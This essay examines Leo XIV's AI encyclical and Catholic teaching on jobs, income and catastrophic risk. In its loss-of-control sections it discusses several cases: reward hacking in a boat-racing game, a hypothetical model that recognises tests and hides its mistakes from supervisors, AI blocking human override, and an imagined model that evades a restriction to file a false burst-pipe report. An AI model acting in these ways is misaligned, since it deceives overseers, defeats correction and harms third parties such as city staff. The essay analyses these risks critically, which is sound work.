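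This does not prove that AI caused the gap. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which would have affected many of the same office jobs. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

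Studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They got the same result when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

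Both findings could be true. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so the average could hide a fall among programmers. A programmer who takes a job in a café also still counts as employed, and her loss shows up in her earnings. There could also have been a rise too small to be statistically significant.

If AI causes part of the gap, it mostly harms people who have not been hired. A firm that leaves forty junior posts unfilled has dismissed no one, and could pass a test that covered only existing jobs. Leo XIV's criteria would therefore have to include the posts that firms stop opening. This would fit his concerns, since he calls job insecurity particularly devastating for the young, who form friendships and learn responsibility at work. John Paul II had already written in 1981 about unemployment among educated people when demand for their labour falls.

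The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range from 6 to 16 million. Only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and some 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. These are a consultancy's projections, but they suggest that courses alone will not be enough. Levin adds that a 55-year-old laid off in Detroit may not be able to become a nurse in Arizona without leaving his friends and his ageing mother. Leo asks for support for both training and social ties, but these can conflict when the new job is far from home.

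### If AI did nearly all paid work

Now suppose that AI does nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people can. The government taxes the owners of the AI systems and pays every adult enough for a comfortable life. The former claims handler has a house, good healthcare and all the free time she wants. Levin thinks Leo did not envisage anything so drastic, and reads paragraph 149 as opposing a universal basic income. That reading goes too far, since Leo denies only that money can be the sole response. John Paul II based unemployment benefits on the right to life and the common use of goods, so by his reasoning the handler's income would be hers by right.

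In paragraph 154 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV describes a technically advanced society that guarantees employment to only a small fraction of its people. He fears that the rest would suffer "forced inactivity", with no responsibility or daily tasks, and that their culture would become poorer.

An obvious objection is that meaningful activity need not be employment. The handler could sing in a choir, coach a football team or look after her grandchildren, and many retired people with enough money live contentedly this way. For people in miserable jobs, the change would be a relief. ITIF observes that throughout history people have had to work to earn a living, not to lift their spirits.

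Catholics can accept much of this objection, because John Paul's definition of work never required a wage. *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (Barrows, 2026), a favourable reading from the free-market Acton Institute, also stresses that unpaid work can help people grow. An essay in Catholic Stand complains that Leo made too little use of this idea, because he defends the worker's place in paid employment without asking what work would be once most people's labour was no longer needed there. The essay proposes care, stewardship and worship as forms of work that would survive. The criticism is fair for the chapter as a whole, though Leo does write that where work diminishes, people must rethink its nature and its connection to citizenship, a task he leaves to others.

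The experience of being needed is harder to replace. The handler's work mattered to her partly because people with flooded houses depended on it. If AI now settles their claims faster and more fairly, she cannot serve them by insisting on settling them herself. John Paul's account has a weakness here, because he located the value of work mainly in the person who does it. Digging holes and filling them in again is also a person's act, but hardly anyone would find dignity in it. People want their work to be useful, so its subjective value depends on its results more than he allowed. Preserving paid jobs that AI could do better would give people a timetable and colleagues, but they would know that nobody needed their work.

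Some activities would still be worth doing because it matters who does them. A dying man wants his friend beside him, and a child wants her own father rather than a more efficient substitute. Citizens who sit on a jury or a town council are governing themselves, and they would stop doing so if they left the work to AI. Such work could fill many lives, but it would not reach everyone. A shy man with no family can find company at an ordinary job without having to ask for it. So Leo is right that a generous income would not be enough, but that does not mean the remedy has to be paid employment. A society could also pay people to care for one another, as John Paul suggested for mothers, or give every adult some public duty.

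The handler would also have lost power. While the insurer needed her, she could bargain, join a strike or leave for a competitor. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, makes a secular version of this argument for full employment over cash payments, and Irwin and Brown quote him as saying that tight job markets "give workers options". Levin says general strikes have historically been a last defence against tyranny. People who live on a payment from the state or from the owners of AI have no labour to withdraw if the payment shrinks or comes with conditions. John Paul's case for shared ownership would therefore matter more once most paid work had gone. A citizen who owned part of the AI systems and had a say in running them would be much harder to ignore than one who only received a payment.

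## Whether the teaching covers catastrophe and loss of control

Shared ownership of AI systems would do citizens little good if the owners could not control them. The popes and their departments have written at length about who should own and govern AI. A word search gives a first idea of how much they have written about AI that causes mass death or that people cannot stop.

### What the texts contain

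The table covers the Vatican's 2025 note, Leo XIV's encyclical, and the body of the Rome Call as the Pontifical Academy for Life published it.

| Term or idea | Rome Call (2020) | *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential" | Absent | Paragraph 101, on weapons that might threaten humanity's survival | Paragraph 52, on a person's own sense of worth; paragraph 78, on people at the margins of society |
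| "Extinction" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "Superintelligence" | Absent | Paragraph 9, as something AGI might become | Absent |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | Absent | Paragraph 9, on researchers' ambitions; paragraph 104, on false hopes | Absent |
| "Loss of control" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weaker human control over machines | Only a warning about technologies that gradually replace people | Paragraph 45, on models that learn independently; paragraph 99, on weapons; paragraph 104, on the world's resources | Paragraph 197, on weapons |
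| Destruction of humanity | Absent | Paragraph 101; paragraph 103, on "self-destruction" | Paragraph 194, on nuclear weapons |

In his letter, Leo XIV names cryptocurrencies, cyberbullying, the water that AI systems consume and the children who crush rock for rare earths. Because the letter is so specific, its omission of superintelligence looks more like a choice than an oversight, especially since a group of scientists had addressed an appeal to him on the subject eight months earlier. A word search can still mislead, because a principle as broad as solidarity may cover dangers that nobody had thought of.

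Leo's citations support the same reading. He cites paragraphs 44 and 45 of the 2025 note when discussing accountability, and paragraphs 99 and 103 when discussing weapons. He does not cite paragraph 101, which warns of existential risk. Paragraph 45 contains the other important warning, that people's control over AI may diminish, but he uses it only to support the point that someone must answer for a system's decisions. But he still refers readers to the note for a fuller treatment of AI, so Catholics can take its warnings as still in force.

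Leo XIV often uses the word "control" in the encyclical, but mostly for power that some people hold over others. He describes companies controlling platforms, traffickers controlling victims, and a technocratic paradigm that is partly a wish for total control. AI safety researchers usually mean people's control over AI systems, which may be too weak. A company can have too much control over its customers and too little over its own model, but Leo mainly prepares his readers to notice the first problem.

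### The case that the teaching applies

Hardly anyone disputes that the teaching applies to people who use AI for mass killing, since the commandment against killing already forbids it. Leo XIV also warns researchers that they may be cooperating unknowingly in violence, and he wants AI models to have appropriate boundaries. This gives developers a reason to make a model refuse questions from someone planning a poisoning. He does not mention engineered diseases, but the principle is clear enough without that example.

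Loss of control needs a longer argument, which can naturally begin with duties to future generations. Extinction poses a puzzle for those duties, because it would leave no future generations to be wronged. Leo XIV's definition of development avoids the puzzle. It requires development to open the future to those who come later, so a project that might close off the future altogether does not meet that definition, whether or not anyone would exist to be wronged.

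Leo XIV was writing about war when he ruled out entrusting irreversible decisions to AI, but his reason, that moral judgement requires conscience, holds in peacetime too. If AI ran a country's electricity grid, engineers could undo most of its choices as long as they could override it. If it learned to block the override, they could undo none of them, not even ordinary ones such as which power station to start first. The rule against entrusting irreversible decisions to AI is therefore also a reason not to entrust ordinary ones to a system that people cannot correct.

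A sentence from Francis's speech to the G7, which the Vatican departments quote in a footnote on accountability, supports this reading. He said people would condemn humanity to a future without hope if they lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. Francis was describing a permanent loss of control that could happen without a machine rebelling, because people would give the control away.

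The timing of precautions matters more for this danger than for most. The 2025 note is weak here, because the Vatican departments expected society to respond as the effects of AI became clearer. That works for a biased hiring filter, which a company can withdraw, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond. Leo XIV does better on employment, where he says it is not enough to react once jobs have disappeared. If governments must act in advance to save jobs, which people can sometimes get back, they have far more reason to act in advance to prevent permanent harm.

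The encyclical calls for slower adoption and an end to the race for more powerful algorithms. Both would also help, whichever danger one fears most, because a company in a hurry is more likely to release a system it does not understand. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave some support to Leo's diagnosis when he spoke at the launch. According to AI Spectrum India's *Pope Leo XIV issues AI encyclical*, he acknowledged that commercial, geopolitical and competitive pressures on companies like his can conflict with society's long-term interests, and he asked for outside oversight, including from religious institutions.

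### The case that it does not

These arguments extend the texts in a direction their authors mostly did not take. The Vatican's 2025 note calls AI an extension of human power, "like any tool". On that view, an AI system is dangerous only when a dangerous or careless person uses it. Leo XIV rejects the idea that tools are neutral and holds instead that technology takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This leaves out characteristics that come from none of these people, although he also writes that developers grow AI systems without designing every detail.

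A company could do everything Leo asks, without monopolising anything or imposing a morality on anyone, and still not control its model. In a hypothetical example, the company is owned by its workers and has published its model's values after two years of public meetings in forty countries. Anyone can appeal against the model's decisions, and an elected council can delay the company's products. The company then trains a new model, which behaves perfectly in every test because it has learned to recognise tests. Once in use, the model starts hiding its mistakes from the people who supervise it.

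Leo's demands would be of some use there. The council could stop the product if it found out in time, and a company without shareholders to please might listen. But the council would need to know what to look for, and the encyclical's main question about alignment, whose values a model should have, does not help with that. More scientific research into how these systems work is the most relevant thing Leo XIV asks for, but also the one he develops least.

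He also advises against naive enthusiasm and "unfounded fears". This is sensible, but he does not explain how to tell which fears are unfounded. A reader who already thinks that loss of control is fiction can therefore take the advice as agreement, while one who has read the 2025 note can take it as a request for evidence.

### Whether a machine needs a conscience to be dangerous

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, welcomes much of the encyclical, especially the admission that nobody fully understands how AI works. He thinks its worst flaw is that it doesn't discuss a misaligned superintelligence. He thinks the most likely explanation for this omission is paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI understands anything. Someone who believes that machines only imitate intelligence may easily assume that they can never threaten humanity's place in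 the world.

Leo XIV never infers from AI's lack of conscience and understanding that it cannot act against its makers' intentions, so Haggstrom is guessing at what led to the omission. The guess is plausible, though, and the inference is common enough to be worth testing.

The conclusion does not follow. A system acts against its makers' intentions if something in it steers its behaviour towards a result they did not want and it is capable enough to bring that result about. Neither condition requires conscience or experience. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win races in a boat-racing game, and they trained it by rewarding it for points. Although the program understood nothing about boats and had no wish to defy anyone, it found a lagoon where it could go round in circles hitting the same targets. It scored more than human players usually did, while crashing into other boats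 and never finishing the race.

That boat was harmless because it was in a game and the researchers could switch it off. A more capable system could be harmful, depending on what it can do, and paragraph 99 puts no limit on that. Leo XIV grants that AI can imitate people's analytical skills, and a system that imitates planning well enough will produce plans that work.

When Leo denies that AI systems understand, he means that they lack the wisdom that comes from living with other people. A system could lack that wisdom and still keep track of its own situation, including who has the password. The denial would be reassuring if it meant that systems had no working picture of their situation, because such a system could not notice that engineers were about to shut it down, let alone stop them.

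AI's lack of a conscience is a reason for more caution. A person may refuse to carry out a monstrous order, and many plans for mass murder have needed the cooperation of people who might have refused. Leo XIV relies on this point when he argues that machines must not make lethal decisions. The same reasoning applies to any system that could do great harm, military or not.

Haggstrom finds Leo's position more coherent than that of secular critics who dismiss AI as mere next-word prediction. Their argument, he says, would also imply that brains can't understand anything, since a brain is made of simple parts that understand nothing. The pope can answer that people have souls as well as brains. But even if he is right that the soul makes human beings different, things without souls can still hurt them, as the virus that closed churches across the world in 2020 did.

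### Hope and the end of humanity

A commenter on *RTMH*, a post about the encyclical on the forum LessWrong, offers a theological explanation for the silence. Christians believe that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, so the end of humanity has to fit that story. The commenter notes that Leo mentions nuclear war and thinks it could be made to fit, but finds an AI takeover much harder to reconcile with the Second Coming.

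This explanation is ingenious but probably wrong. If the difficulty is that nobody would be left alive to meet Christ, a nuclear war that killed everyone would raise the same difficulty, yet Leo XIV writes openly about weapons capable of destroying all of humanity. His beliefs about the end of the world evidently do not stop him from taking a man-made end seriously, so they are probably not why he left superintelligence out of the letter.

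Some believers may still feel safer than they should. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that God will cut short the days of the last tribulation so that some will survive. Even if this is read as a guarantee against extinction, it doesn't rule out the death of billions or centuries of life under machines that nobody can correct.

Christian hope does not excuse causing human extinction, although it could also lower concern by making extinction seem less final. Near the end of the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that nothing authentically human will be lost, because God will rescue it from nothingness. Christians believe the same about each person who dies, yet they still consider murder a serious wrong, because what God may do afterwards gives nobody permission to kill. Leo also insists that the present is not a predetermined fate and that people can guide the development of technology.

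His advice about what hope requires is less helpful for this danger. He quotes Tolkien, who wrote that it is not our part "to master all the tides of the world" but to uproot the evil in the fields we know, so that those who come later have clean earth to till. This is good advice for a teacher or a nurse, but it suits the head of an AI company less well, because that person's own field is one of the large forces Tolkien calls tides.

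After Hiroshima, Mounier argued in *La petite peur du XXe siècle* (1948) that humanity could now destroy itself and would therefore have to choose to go on living, which he took as the beginning of its maturity. He also reminded readers that the biblical Apocalypse is a book of hope, and he saw hope as a reason to act.

Jacques Ellul, a Protestant from Bordeaux who also came out of the French personalist movement of the 1930s, was much less confident that people can guide technology. He argued in *La Technique* (1954) that technical methods had begun to develop by a logic of their own, because each improvement makes the next one necessary and nobody is in a position to refuse. In his account, people lose control even though the machines have no aims. He would have doubted that Leo could disarm AI by spreading ownership more widely, since the new owners would face the same pressure to adopt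 whatever worked best. French personalism is therefore divided on dangerous machines. Mounier supports Leo's confidence in human control, while Ellul gives reasons to doubt it that Leo does not discuss.

### A false report of a burst pipe

An imagined case can test the criteria. Suppose an AI company is trying out a model on the live internet and asks it to find out how quickly a city repairs its water pipes. The company has set a restriction to stop the model from submitting forms. The city's published figures are out of date, so the model works around the restriction and reports a nonexistent burst pipe to time the response.

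The city's staff cannot find the address, and they discard the report. Six weeks later, the company discovers what happened when an engineer reads through old logs. It then tells the city and cuts off the model's access to the internet.

The teaching makes the company answerable for this, because the model is not a moral agent and cannot take the blame. The short version of the principles on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. Leo XIV would want to know exactly who gave the model access to live websites, who was supposed to be watching, and who had the duty to tell the city. His idea of accountability also includes putting harm right. If the city had sent out a crew, that could have meant paying for the wasted journey and apologising to people whose real leak had to wait.

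The six weeks are the easiest part to judge. Leo's conditions for accountability went unmet during them, because a company cannot justify, monitor or correct an action it has not noticed. The company's critics could easily miss a further objection, based on subsidiarity, that the people who ran the city's website had become part of somebody else's experiment without a chance to agree to it or prepare for it.

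The teaching gives less help with what the company should do next. Cutting off the internet was prudent, but developers also need realistic tests, because a model that behaves well in a sealed laboratory may behave differently outside it. The company has to decide how many clean test results to require before it restores access, and who should check them. Leo's call for slower adoption does not answer these questions, because the model filed its report during a test, before any customer had decided to use it.

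The teaching also does not explain why a model would work around a restriction. The Vatican departments wrote that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned. That is true in this case, but it is not reassuring, because a model can treat an obstacle to its task as part of the task. A good employee understands that "find this information" does not include breaking a lock. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that a model always respects the same limit, and knowing whom to hold responsible does not solve that problem.

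The model acted against its operators' intentions, but people could still stop it, and did once they knew, so this would not be a loss of control in the full sense. The damage was small mainly because the model had little power over what happened after its false report, so the small amount of damage offers little comfort.

### How readers received the encyclical

Other writers on AI safety shared Haggstrom's disappointment. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) calls the encyclical "woefully dated" and compares it to an AI ethics paper from 2022, full of sensible advice about bias, water and data. The article points out that a Vatican note had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk sixteen months earlier, and that Benanti had been firmer about superintelligence. The charge of being dated is too broad, because people are still losing loans and jobs over unexplained scores, but the comparison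 with the earlier note is hard to rebut.

One of the article's readers thought the head of an AI company would much rather be lectured on data and water than face a demand that nobody release an advanced model before independent experts have evaluated it. Leo XIV does ask for independent oversight, but he does not make it a condition of release, so a company could accept his wording without delaying a release.

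Another reader of Transformer defended the pope, arguing that nobody knows whether AI will keep improving quickly or level off, and that warnings many people find exaggerated could backfire. The uncertainty was real in May, though the mathematical discoveries of the autumn have made an early plateau look less likely. Leo could have written, without predicting anything, that companies must stop if they come near to building systems they cannot correct. That would be true on either forecast, and he would have lost nothing if such systems were never built.

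The commenter at *RTMH* noticed that Leo's comparison of AI to something that grows also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and regretted that nothing else from the book had made an impression. Leo may have got the comparison elsewhere, since AI researchers, including Olah, had used it before. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who grow a system cannot choose what it will end up wanting, and so should not build superintelligence at all. Leo XIV starts from much the same point but asks for more research and for moral discernment, without considering what the systems might grow into.

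Many secular critics of the AI industry would say that Leo was right not to focus on catastrophe. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors responded to a call for a pause in AI development by arguing that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts from the harm companies are already doing. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), TechCrunch read the encyclical similarly, seeing AI as only "the hook" and the problems that concern Leo as older. SSRC's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* approves of how the pope recasts the risks of AI in terms of dignity and the common good. It uses the word "existential" to describe changes to society rather than the end of society.

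The sceptics are right that a society can neglect its present victims while it worries about the future, but this does not show that the future danger is small. Some remedies address both concerns. Mandatory inspections, for example, make it harder for a company to hide either a biased model or an uncontrollable one.

Christian readers mostly welcomed the tone. In The Week's *AI*, a round-up of opinion, the evangelical theologian Russell Moore says Leo fears that people will become more like machines, not that machines will outpace people. National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* quotes the legal scholar Paolo Carozza, who found the encyclical very hopeful and "not a doomsaying one". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reports that Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America, thought it would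 lead people who build these tools to ask what it means to be human. But The Week also reports that Matthew Walther, writing in The New York Times, thought Leo had not gone nearly far enough.

Moore and the safety researchers describe the letter in nearly the same way, though they disagree about its merits. Moore praises Leo for worrying about something other than machines that outpace people, and the researchers criticize him for it. Their agreement about the letter's content makes it harder to argue that the critics missed a warning hidden in the text.

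Olah's presence at the launch also drew attention. VKTR quotes him as saying that "the Church's voice is especially needed" in discussions that include the effects of increasingly autonomous systems. Transformer wrote that he spoke more clearly than the pope about sharing the wealth from AI with the whole world, and Haggstrom heard in his very polite speech a hint that paragraph 99 is wrong. Anthropic stood to gain from appearing beside a pope, and Olah's request for outside criticism did not commit the company to anything specific. Still, he admitted that his company's incentives conflict with the public interest, and that admission supports binding rules more than it supports trusting the company.

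Haggstrom also claims that large parts of the encyclical are very likely AI-generated. He relies on two short reports, one by Daniel Filan and one by a writer called Linch, who names Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. Even if they are right, the letter's authority does not change, because popes have always used drafters and an encyclical binds Catholics through the pope who issues it. Haggstrom's worry is that if AI systems may have values that conflict with ours, people should be careful about letting them help write the advice on how to deal with them.

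### Vatican statements since the encyclical

In October, Leo came closer to what the safety researchers wanted when he ranked reliable systems above very powerful but unpredictable ones before the Geneva weapons talks. The encyclical has no rule quite like this one, which treats a system's unpredictability as a reason against the system itself, whoever owns it.

A company might have to choose between releasing a modest model that behaves as its developers expect and a more capable one that sometimes gets around their restrictions. If Leo's October standard applied to civilian AI, the company should prefer the first, even if its competitors do not. But the statement concerned weapons and has less formal weight than an encyclical, so a company could reply that he did not mean it to cover civilian AI. Catholics would treat it as settled teaching only if he repeated it about other kinds of AI.

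That same month he complained that institutions able to apply known principles were missing. The supervisory organisation that the Holy See's diplomats proposed again in November could be such an institution. It could take up questions the burst pipe case leaves open, such as how much testing is enough and who checks it. To help against loss of control, it would need to see companies' test results as they came in. Someone can read a log six weeks later and still assign responsibility for a false report, but by then a system could already have copied itself elsewhere.
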